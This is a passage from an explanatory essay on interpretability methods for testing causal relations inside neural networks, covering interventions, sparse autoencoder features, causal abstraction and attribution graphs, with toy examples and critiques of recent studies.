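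Geometry could still represent a one-way relation differently. Every dog is an animal but not every animal is a dog, and a follow-up by Park and others, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, links such hierarchies to how the vectors are arranged. Suppose the vector for "dog" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part. The inner product of "dog" and "animal" is then the squared length of "animal", which is less than the squared length of "dog". Although the inner product is symmetric, comparing it with the two squared lengths shows which concept is more general. However, the LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the geometric patterns in both papers appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't according to the theory.

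A similar test for causation could train a score uᵀMv on known causes and effects, where the matrix M can be asymmetric so that swapping u and v can change the result. Even if the score worked on new pairs, it might only reflect that "virus" is usually a cause and "death" usually an effect. Testing words that play both roles would be a better check. Fever is an effect of flu and a cause of sweating, so a score that always treated it as an effect would get the second pair wrong.

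## How can one test whether one internal variable drives another?

A score such as uᵀMv, if it worked, would show what a language model has stored about causes and effects in the world. Interventions can answer the separate question of whether the model's own fever variable drives its disease variable during computation.

The test for two internal variables A and B has five steps:

1. **Find candidates.** A probe gives a direction in the activations that predicts a chosen concept. A sparse autoencoder works without a chosen concept. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few features out of thousands, where each feature is a direction with a strength. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that make it strong.
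2. **Intervene on A.** Ablation removes A, steering adds more of it, and activation patching gives it the value it had on another input.
3. **Measure B.** The final output alone, which is what Ding and Zhang measured in their erasure experiment, doesn't show whether A acted through B.
4. **Swap the roles**, intervening on B and measuring A.
5. **Compare with controls.** Disturbing a network almost anywhere changes something, so A should have a larger effect than a random direction of the same length at the same place. A stricter control is another feature that resembles A in some respect, such as its usual strength.

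If h is the list of activations, u is a direction of length 1 that represents A, and h′ is the list from another input, the three interventions replace h with:

- **Ablation:** h − (u·h)u
- **Steering:** h + λu, where λ sets the size of the push
- **Activation patching:** h + (u·h′ − u·h)u

### A network with three variables

Suppose a network takes a number x as input. Its first layer computes f = x and g = x, and its second layer computes d = 2f. All three variables are perfectly correlated, so a probe can predict d exactly from either f or g. More data wouldn't help tell f from g, because f and g are always equal. The table shows what interventions do when x is 3.

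| Intervention | f | g | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Raise f by 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Raise g by 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Raise d by 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

Activation patching also shows that only f drives d. Copying f from a run where x is 5 changes d to 10, while copying g from that run leaves d at 6. A regression of d on g would have a slope of 2, even though changing g does not affect d.

### What the wiring settles in advance

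The result in the last row of the table was certain in advance, because later layers can't affect earlier ones. In language models, later tokens (words or parts of words) also can't affect earlier ones. These models keep a separate column of activations for each token, and only attention moves information between columns, always from earlier tokens to later ones.

**The direction of an effect is therefore informative only if both concepts are present in both an early and a late layer, and the researcher tests both orders.** One test raises early fever and measures late disease, and the other raises early disease and measures late fever. For example, suppose a network computes

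- late fever = early fever
- late disease = early disease + 2 × early fever

Raising early fever by 1 raises late disease by 2, but raising early disease leaves late fever unchanged. The wiring allowed an effect in either direction, so this difference reflects what the network learned.

Real networks make this comparison harder. The two variables may have different scales, so the researcher should divide each effect by the normal spread of the variable it changes, and scale each push in the same way. The directions for fever and disease may also overlap, so that pushing along one moves the activations along the other. In many networks, including most language models, each layer adds its result to the existing activations, which carries the overlap forward. Let u and v be directions of length 1 for fever and disease, the same in both layers, and let J be the matrix that gives the response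 of the layers in between to a small push. Then:

- effect of early fever on late disease = v·u + vᵀJu
- effect of early disease on late fever = u·v + uᵀJv

The first term is the same in both lines because it comes only from the overlap. The difference between the two effects comes only from the layers in between, so it is a better measure of causal direction than either effect alone. This fails if the network stores a concept along different directions in different layers.

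Word order also matters in language models. If every prompt mentions the fever before the disease, nothing at the word "disease" can affect the activations at the word "fever". The researcher could use prompts with both orders, or measure both concepts at a later word.

### From plural nouns to plural verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, tested connections of this kind in Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and about 70 million parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. In a sentence that begins "The dogs that the woman sees", the next verb must agree with "dogs", not "woman".

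They trained sparse autoencoders on the model and looked for features whose strengths hardly overlapped between the singular and plural sentences. They then used 367 verb pairs, such as "is" and "are", to check which of these features affected the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. One feature in the first layer activates strongly on plural nouns, and another in the last layer promotes plural verbs.

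To test whether the noun feature drives the verb feature, they ran the plural sentence but gave the noun feature on "dogs" the strength it has on "dog". They measured

effect = (verb feature after the swap − its plural value) / (its singular value − its plural value)

If the verb feature were normally 8 in the plural sentence and 0 in the singular one, and fell to 2 after the swap, the effect would be (2 − 8)/(0 − 8) = 0.75. The measured average over sentences with clauses like "that the woman sees" was also 0.75. So, on average, changing this one feature had three quarters of the effect of changing the word itself.

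The opposite swap, from singular to plural, had a smaller effect. In larger models, removing a feature and adding it also had effects of different sizes. In Gemma-2-2b, removing the main plural-noun feature moved the choice of verb 56% of the way to the singular, while adding it moved the choice only 26% of the way to the plural. In Llama-3.1-8b, the figures were 46% and 69%. Testing only removal (ablation) or only addition (steering) could therefore underestimate a connection.

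The noun feature is in an earlier layer and on an earlier word than the verb feature, so the experiment measures the strength of the connection, not its direction.

#### Two checks that changed the conclusion

A single attention head carries 56% of this effect from the noun to the end of the sentence. To learn how the head finds the right noun, Solinsky and Pakhomov trained another autoencoder on the vectors that determine which earlier words the head attends to. They removed each of its 1,024 features in turn, and in 113 cases (11.04%) this weakened the connection by more than half. Removing 1,024 random directions one at a time did the same in 11.62% of cases, so they abandoned the analysis.

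The other check concerned a feature in the fifth layer. Raising it at the end of these sentences made the model strongly prefer plural verbs. In undisturbed runs, however, its strength followed the number of the nearer noun, "woman", and not that of the subject. The feature can drive the choice of verb, but the model doesn't use it to make the verb agree with a distant subject. **An intervention shows what a variable can do, and a researcher also has to check that the variable changes as expected in normal operation.**

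### Readable is not the same as used

Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested whether image networks use concepts to classify drawings. The drawings came in 18 classes, each a combination of a layout, a shape and a type of edge. In one test, they removed a concept such as "horizontal" from a network's representation and checked whether classification failed for the classes that involve the concept but not for the others. Probes could read the concepts consistently, but the networks failed the tests of causality. The networks may still have used the concepts, because Lovering and Pavlick removed only the single direction that best separated each concept from its alternatives, and the same information could have remained along other directions.

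Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared when probes can read information from a model's activations with when the model uses that information in its answers. The study tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training on four types of question. After 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, probes could already read the correct answer, scoring at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the same scale, the largest model's own answers rose from 0.52 early in training to 0.91 at the end. The information was therefore in the activations long before the model's answers reflected it, though the early probes may have been detecting little more than the wording of the prompt.

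Xun then pushed the activations along the probe's direction and compared the effect with that of pushes of the same length in random directions at the same place. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point, the two effects differed by no more than two standard deviations. By chance alone, about two of the 48 would fall outside that range. Five did, and four of those moved the answers the wrong way, all within the first 2,000 steps.

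Xun concludes that later layers increasingly ignore the variable, but this goes beyond the evidence. For the two largest models, the measurement noise was about 0.03, while the largest effect anywhere in the study was 0.016, so the study could easily have missed a small real effect. A repetition on two models from another family, OLMo-2, gave weaker results in the same direction.

A push along a probe's direction can also fail to reveal that the network uses a variable. Suppose the first layer of the toy network has 100 units that all equal x, and only one of them, f, feeds into d. A probe for x would probably weight all 100 equally, so a push of length 1 along its direction raises each unit by 0.1, and d by 0.2. A random push of length 1 also typically changes f by about 0.1, up or down. Xun's comparison would therefore not distinguish the probe's direction from a random one, although d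 depends entirely on x.

Features from sparse autoencoders can be misleading in a similar way. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For each of 16 names, an autoencoder found features that were strong when that name was the right answer and weak when it was the wrong one. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 on a logarithmic scale, roughly halving the odds from about 40 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The removal hardly affected prompts with other answers, so these features do contribute to the answers they seem to stand for.

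The most selective features weren't the most influential. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as strong when Sid was the right answer as when he was the wrong one, and removing it lowered the score by 0.34. The feature for "Jane" was only 19 times as strong, but removing it lowered the score by 1.16. Across ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56, although with so few features, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features were nearly as strong as before, but removing them had less than half the effect. So a feature can remain readable in a new context and still lose much of its influence.

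The largest of these studies, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tested features that each stand for a single word, so there was little doubt about what each one should do. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, removing such a feature lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than removing control features did. The controls were random features from the same autoencoder whose average strength was within a factor of two of the tested feature's.

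Cho and colleagues had selected features whose directions resemble the model's vector for the word, and removing such a direction near the output will tend to lower the word's score whatever the feature does. So besides matching for strength, they compared the features with others that resembled a word's vector to the same degree. The difference remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested. This is good evidence that the features contribute, but a lower score for a word doesn't make the feature "necessary", since the model may still choose the word.

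They also found that removing features from early layers disturbed later layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing features from late layers. Much of this difference arises because a feature can affect only the layers after it, and early features have more of those. In a 26-layer model, a feature in the first quarter is followed by about 22 layers on average, compared with about three for a feature in the last quarter.

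Cho and colleagues, Munigety, Xun and Solinsky and Pakhomov all tested the effect of an earlier variable on a later one or on the output. None of them took two concepts, A and B, that are both present in early and late layers and compared the effect of early A on late B with the effect of early B on late A.

### Patched states unlike any natural state

Interventions can create activations that a network never produces by itself. In the toy network, f and g are always equal, so raising f alone creates a state that no input could cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Enough patches will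 produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also found that three common intervention methods all produced states in real networks that differed from the natural ones.

This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, as they do when d = 2f. But suppose the network instead computes

d = 2g + 2 × max(0, f − g)

On natural inputs f equals g, so the second term is always 0. Raising f by 1 still raises d by 2, but now the effect goes through a part of the network that natural inputs never activate.

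Grant and colleagues give an example where this changes the network's answer. A layer with four activations, a to d, feeds three units, each of which outputs 0 if its total is negative:

- Unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- Unit 2: b − 0.5
- Unit 3: a + b − c − d

The network classifies an input as A if the sum of the three units is positive. A common way to turn an example of class B into class A is to add the difference between the two classes' average activations, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

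| State | a, b, c, d | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first kind | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second kind | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First kind of B plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second kind of B plus the difference | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
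| Average of class A | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention succeeds for both kinds of B, but for the first kind it succeeds only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Someone who looked only at the network's outputs would wrongly think they had found how it recognises class A.

One remedy is to compare the active units with those active in natural runs, which would expose unit 3. Another is to move the patched state to the nearest mixture of natural class A states. In this example, both patched states move to the average of class A, and the network no longer recognises them as A. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect came from the unnatural state. But the average is itself a state that never occurs, and the last row of the table shows that the network doesn't recognise it as A. This remedy can therefore reject an intervention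 for the wrong reason.

They also recommend testing an intervention in several contexts, because an unnatural state may cause no visible change in one context and a wrong answer in another. When training an intervention, they add a penalty for moving away from natural states that have the intended values. On artificial data, the penalty reduced a measure of this distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with no loss of accuracy. They warn that smaller distances reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

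The size of an intervention also matters. At the first training point Xun tested, the largest model's activations typically measured 0.038 along the probe's direction, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times as large. This may be why some early pushes moved answers the wrong way. Solinsky and Pakhomov's swaps are safer because each feature takes a strength it has in a real sentence. But other plural features on "dogs" keep their plural values, so the model processes a noun that is partly singular and partly plural.

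### Backup pathways

The same network can also lead to the opposite mistake, because 2g + 2 × max(0, f − g) equals 2 × max(f, g). If x is 3, d stays at 6 when either f or g alone is set to 0, but falls to 0 when both are. Someone who ablated them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects d.

A backup pathway takes over when another fails, so natural inputs may never activate it. To find out which variable normally drives d, a researcher can hold the backup at its normal value during the intervention, which here means keeping max(0, f − g) at 0. Setting g to 0 then reduces d to 0, while setting f to 0 leaves d at 6, so g is the normal driver. This method requires knowing where the backup is. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a similar method to separate direct from indirect connections between features. They changed the first feature, then returned the features in between to their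 normal values.

Without that knowledge, researchers can remove several candidates together. Munigety removed fifteen name features at once and found that GPT-2 still gave the right name on 98% of prompts. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways, but the result could occur without them. The ten features that the paper lists belong to ten different names, so removing fifteen probably removes only one or two that matter for any given prompt. Removing one reduces the right name's advantage of about 3.7 by only about 0.7, which leaves it well ahead. A more informative test would remove every feature for "Mary" and use prompts where Mary is the answer.

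Munigety also calls one attention head a backup because patching in its output from a run with the right names moved the model away from the right answer. That result is evidence that the head works against the right answer. A backup should instead have little effect while the main pathway is intact, and a larger effect once that pathway is removed.

Cho and colleagues found signs of redundancy with one family of autoencoders, LlamaScope. After they removed a word's feature, the word's rank among the model's candidates stayed within about twice its original value for 96–98% of features. With another family, GemmaScope, the figure was 62–71% on two of the three models. They read the rank from the layer where they removed the feature, so later layers could not have compensated for the removal. When the rank stayed within that range, either the remaining activations still encoded the word or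 the feature had contributed little in the first place. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference between the two families to how the autoencoders were trained, but it could also come from the language models, because the full comparison used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and GemmaScope only on Gemma models.

The number of possible experiments grows quickly when researchers remove features together. Fifteen features have 32,768 possible combinations, so in practice a researcher needs a hypothesis about which features can substitute for each other.

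## How can one test a proposed causal structure inside a network?

**Causal abstraction** is a way of stating and testing a specific hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if interventions on the model correctly predict the effects of matching interventions on the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a method with three steps:

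1. Write down a small causal model that might explain the network's outputs.
2. Map each variable in the model to a part of the network.
3. Change a variable in the model and the matching part of the network in the same way, and check whether the two outputs agree.

### Adding three numbers

In one example, a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = a + b, stores S in a particular group of units, and then adds c.

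The test is an **interchange intervention**, which gives a variable the value it has on a different input. Suppose the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6. In the causal model, S takes its source value of 9 and c keeps its base value of 3, so the output is 12. In the network, the researchers copy the activations of the chosen units from the source run into the base run, which is ordinary activation patching. If those units hold S, the network will output 12 instead of 6.

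This pair of inputs would be a poor test on its own. Each source number is 3 more than the matching base number, so copying the sum of any two raises the total by 6. A source of 4, 6, 9 is more informative.

| What the copied units hold | Output, source 4, 5, 6 | Output, source 4, 6, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

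The causal model is an abstraction of the network only if their outputs after the swap agree for every pair of inputs. Real networks rarely achieve this, so researchers report the **interchange intervention accuracy**, the share of tested pairs where the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 for every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and the causal model.

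Swapping the wrong units will still give the predicted output for some pairs. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, the base and source have the same a + b in 6.7% of pairs. The swap should change nothing in those pairs, so units with no effect on the output would score 6.7%. If the outputs are yes or no, such units could easily score 50%. Geiger and colleagues therefore focus on pairs where the swap should change the output.

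### Telling rival structures apart

The same test can show which of two internal variables causes the other. Suppose a network outputs 3(a + b) + c, and probes detect two variables, A = a + b and B = 2(a + b), so the output equals A + B + c. The network could compute B from A, A from B, or both separately from the input. These three structures behave identically on ordinary inputs.

For the base input 1, 2, 3, A is 3, B is 6 and the output is 12. For the source input 4, 5, 6, A is 9 and B is 18.

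| Structure | Output after A takes its source value | Output after B takes its source value |
|---|---|---|
| A drives B | 30 | 24 |
| B drives A | 18 | 30 |
| The input drives both | 18 | 24 |

The output is enough to identify the structure here because A and B each affect it directly. If the output were B + c, the last two structures would give the same results, and the researchers would have to measure A as well.

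Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A small causal model generates the correct answers by comparing matching words, then phrases, then whole sentences. A network based on BERT, an early language model, got 88% of the answers right, and an older type of network got 46%.

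For each hypothesis, the researchers took 1,000 examples and looked for the largest subset in which every swap gave the predicted result. BERT had a substantial subset for almost every step of the causal model, while the older network's subsets were much smaller. Probes could read the relation between the two object phrases, such as "no bread", at nearly every location the researchers tried, but swaps worked at only a few. So at most locations where the information was readable, the network did not use it in the way the causal model predicted.

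### Learning where a variable is

A network can spread a variable over several units, so that no single unit holds it. Suppose a network computes (a + b) × c, and one of its layers has two units:

- p = (a + b) + c
- q = (a + b) − c

The output is (p² − q²)/4, which equals (a + b) × c. If the base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, replacing the base's value of S = a + b with the source's should change the output from 3 × 3 = 9 to 9 × 3 = 27.

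| Copied from the source run | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 15 | 0 | 56.25 |
| q | 6 | 3 | 6.75 |
| p + q, leaving p − q unchanged | 12 | 6 | 27 |

Neither unit passes the test, but the direction p + q does. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced **distributed alignment search**, which learns such directions:

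1. Choose a variable in the causal model, a layer of the network, and a number of dimensions k.
2. Start with some rotation R of the layer's activations.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations. Copy the first k coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the causal model's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
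5. Repeat with many pairs, then measure the accuracy on new ones.

In the example, k is 1 and R is a 45-degree rotation. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the number of dimensions.

In its first two experiments, the method found perfect alignments for whether two things are equal and for whether one word entails another. On closer inspection, the entailment representation, unlike the equality representation, broke down into representations of the individual words. A perfect score for a variable can therefore hide finer structure.

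The search also makes the test easier to pass than if a researcher had named the units in advance, because it selects whichever directions make the hypothesis look best. Complicated probes have the same weakness.

### How flexible can the map be?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes empty if the map can be any invertible function. Every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

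- The possible inputs form a list, possibly an infinite one, as texts and digital images do.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the important one. If each input produces distinct activations, those activations identify the input, and a sufficiently flexible map can use them to compute the value of any variable in the algorithm. After a swap, the map can convert the result into whatever activations make the network give the required answer, so almost all of the algorithm's computation happens in the map rather than in the network.

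This would make the test useless for causal direction. "A drives B" and "B drives A" are both correct algorithms for computing 3(a + b) + c. If a network had enough layers to fit each, the theorem would provide a perfect map for both.

Sutter and colleagues also tested flexible maps on tasks such as completing the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The hypothesis was that one internal variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, this hypothesis fitted Pythia language models perfectly even before any training, when the models couldn't do the task. By contrast, the accuracy of linear maps for a model with 410 million parameters roughly followed the model's own improvement at the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

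The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it from limited data. On a different task, one algorithm scored about 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the maps still not being flexible enough. The flexible maps also did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from the maps' training data.

Testing on new kinds of input is therefore one answer to the objection. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the problem to an old one in philosophy, where "triviality arguments" persuaded many people that a physical system does not perform a computation just because it can be mapped onto one. They argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question of which maps to allow. This seems right, but the new inputs have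 to differ enough from the old ones, because the flexible maps for untrained networks did well on new sentences with familiar names.

#### Linear maps can mislead too

Another answer is to allow only linear maps, but a linear map can also find a structure that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network has two units in one layer, both computed from the input:

- u = a + b
- v = a + b + c

The output is v, and u is connected to nothing. We can also describe the layer with two new variables, S = u and T = v − u, so that the output is S + T. Swapping S while holding T fixed changes v to u′ + (v − u), where u′ is the source value of u. For the usual inputs this is 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted, and the swap also gives the predicted answer for every other pair. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, even though changing u alone never affects the output.

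Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a logic circuit with the same property to show that one system can be divided into variables in different ways. Both descriptions make correct predictions, but about different interventions, because setting u changes one unit and setting S changes two. **Whether a + b drives the output therefore depends on the choice of variables**, and a score of 100% does not show which choice matches the network's wiring.

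*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "parasite feature" for a structure that a map creates by joining two unrelated directions, one that tracks something in the input and one that controls the output. The authors imagine adding a unit to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject and has no outgoing connections. A linear map could join this unit to the direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping "gender" would then change "is" to "are", so the model would appear to make verbs plural after "woman".

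They report finding parasite features in two tasks, grammatical agreement and adding two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In an earlier exchange about a similar illusion, some researchers replied that an intervention may legitimately use directions that normally have no effect, which makes it harder to say what counts as an error. That reply is reasonable if the goal is to control the network, but not if it is to learn what normally causes what. In the toy network, changing u alone would expose the mistake.

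A good fit is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Sun and Toneva (2026) also emphasise this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, citing earlier work showing that several algorithms can match one part of a network and that one algorithm can match several parts.

### Hypotheses that fit only some inputs

Intermediate scores are common and hard to interpret. An accuracy of 78% might mean that a hypothesis is slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases with a graph in which each point is an input. They connect two inputs if swaps between them give the predicted result in both directions, then look for groups in which nearly all the inputs are connected to each other.

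In their first case, they trained GPT-2 small to compute

y = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃

where each o is true half the time. Distributed alignment search found a location in the seventh layer that seemed to hold the final answer, y, with an accuracy of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "o₁ and o₂" was true. When it is false, y equals o₃, so a location that held only o₃ would look as though it held y.

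The measured accuracy is close to what this explanation predicts. If the location holds only o₃, a swap gives the predicted answer whenever the source's o₃ is true, which is half the time. When that o₃ is false, the answer is right only if "o₁ and o₂" has the same value in both inputs, which has probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%. The expected accuracy is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 81%.

They then added "o₁ and o₂" to the hypothesis as a separate variable and repeated the process, which in turn separated o₁ from this new variable. This supports the formula's structure over the alternative (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃), which gives the same outputs.

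The second case used a larger model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The prompts listed ten people and what each was doing, such as filling a cup with beer, and then asked who had done one of these things. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed the swap test. The hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last one, but badly for those in the middle.

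The third case shows that a high score can be misleading. The researchers looked for a subspace of Llama-3.1-8B that holds the language people speak in a city, and the best one scored only 14.3%. They then found groups of English-speaking cities and of Spanish-speaking cities within which the score was about 98%. But swapping the language of one English-speaking city for another's shouldn't change the answer, so a subspace that did nothing would also score well. The result is therefore too weak to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the subspace captures only coarse clusters of languages, because high scores within one language are no evidence that it holds language at all. Counting only swaps that should change the answer, as in the 2021 study, would avoid this problem.

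### Graphs built from features

Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis before the experiment. Other methods first extract features from the network, then draw arrows between them, and leave the interpretation for later. An early example is *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018), which used autoencoders to extract concepts from image classifiers, then intervened on the networks to learn a causal graph linking inputs, concepts and outputs. Later methods derive their arrows in different ways, so the arrows mean different things.

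#### Arrows from statistics

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, draw arrows between features without intervening on the network. They trained sparse autoencoders on the twelfth layer of GPT-2 Medium, using prompts from three sets of reasoning questions. For each set, they took the 64 most often active features and fitted each one as a weighted sum of the others, with penalties for extra arrows and for loops. An arrow from one feature to another means the first helps predict the second.

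These arrows can't show the direction of computation. All the features come from the same layer, so none of them can drive another within a single pass. The fitting method also chooses directions for the wrong reason. For two features x and y, ignoring the penalties, the total squared error is

- **x → y:** mean of x² + mean of y² − (mean of xy)² / (mean of x²)
- **y → x:** mean of x² + mean of y² − (mean of xy)² / (mean of y²)

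The arrow that starts at the feature with the smaller mean square has the smaller error. So the feature with the larger mean square becomes the effect, and rescaling the features can reverse the arrow.

Meherab and colleagues checked their graphs with a "causal fidelity score", which compares the effect of removing features with many outgoing arrows to the effect of removing random features. A score of 1 means no difference, and their graphs averaged 5.65. However, they computed these effects by setting features to zero in the fitted equations rather than in GPT-2, so the score can't show that the graphs describe the network.

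The score also depends heavily on features with no outgoing arrows. Removing one of these has no effect in the fitted equations, so the ratio becomes enormous, and the researchers cap it at 10. If half of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the other half had the same effect as the chosen ones, the average would be (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many ratios reach the cap, and they interpret 5.65 as a lower bound. The capped ratios could equally mean that the score mostly measures how unevenly the arrows are distributed.

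Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, also start from statistics, but they test the result on the network itself. They connect features in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 2B if their strengths correlate above 0.9 across the words of a prompt. Each connection points to the later layer. Connected features form groups, which often stand for a concept such as China or a relation such as "capital city".

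When the researchers suppressed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, the model gave Abuja as the capital of China. Changing the country this way succeeded in 96% of cases. The equivalent test on verbs, such as getting the model to give the past tense of a different verb from the one in the prompt, succeeded in 48%. These interventions show that the groups affect the model's answers, but they don't test the arrows within a group, which rest on correlation alone.

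#### Arrows from estimated interventions

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced **sparse feature circuits** in 2024. Their nodes are sparse autoencoder features from many layers, and their arrows estimate the effects of activation patching. Patching every feature separately would take too long, so they use the gradient, the rate at which the output score changes as a feature changes:

estimated effect = gradient × (patched value − original value)

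For an arrow from one feature to another, researchers can estimate how much of the first feature's effect on the output passes through the second. They keep only the features and arrows with large estimated effects.

The estimate can fail when the network isn't linear. Suppose the score is max(0, f − 2), and patching changes f from 1 to 5. The true effect is 3, but the gradient at f = 1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Averaging the gradient from f = 1 to f = 5 gives 0.75, and multiplying that by the change in f, 4, gives the true effect of 3. Marks and colleagues use a similar average to make their estimates more accurate.

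They checked each circuit by setting every feature outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remained. This tests whether the circuit's features are enough to produce the behaviour, but not whether each proposed causal link between them is correct.

They also used circuits to improve generalisation. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They then removed the features in its circuit that a person judged to be about gender, and the classifier predicted professions much better on data where gender and profession were unrelated. The circuit showed which features the classifier used, but a person had to decide which of them were irrelevant to the profession.

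#### Arrows from the network's weights

In Anthropic's **attribution graphs**, published in 2025, researchers calculate the arrows from a model's weights. They first train a substitute for the model's layers that process each word separately. The substitute is made of sparse features, each of which reads from one layer and writes to all the later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers then hold fixed the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and add a correction for the substitute's errors.

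With these quantities fixed, the direct effects between features are linear:

arrow from feature i to feature j = strength of i × weight of the path from i to j

The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, apart from a constant. They are exact for the simplified model but could be wrong for the original, so the researchers check the important ones by suppressing or amplifying groups of features in the original.

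These graphs don't explain what produces the attention patterns. Without the corrections, Anthropic's largest substitute model chose the same next word as the original model only about half the time. The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Deng and colleagues add that a graph can contain hundreds of densely connected features, which people have to group by hand.

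### From symptoms to disease and back to symptoms

One example in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is a medical diagnosis by Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt describes a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question is which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model outputs "visual disturbances", which are a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

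In the attribution graph, features for the pregnancy and the reported symptoms activate features for pre-eclampsia, although the prompt doesn't mention the disease. These then activate features for other signs of pre-eclampsia, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine. The graph also contains weaker features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's answer changed to a symptom that fits the rival diagnosis. This supports the claim that the answer depends on an internal diagnosis, not only on direct links between symptoms.

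The direction of computation is

reported symptoms → pre-eclampsia → visual disturbances

In the patient, pre-eclampsia causes both the reported symptoms and the visual disturbances:

reported symptoms ← pre-eclampsia → visual disturbances

So the first arrow in the network runs against the causal direction in the world, and the second runs with it. Someone who read the attribution graph as medical theory would conclude that headaches cause pre-eclampsia. The prompt determines both directions, because it supplies some symptoms and the network has to predict another.

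The model can still give good answers this way because the two structures belong to the same Markov equivalence class. In both, once the disease is known, the reported symptoms provide no further information about visual disturbances. Like the diagnostic network in the hospital example, the model can answer correctly without any record of the direction of causation.

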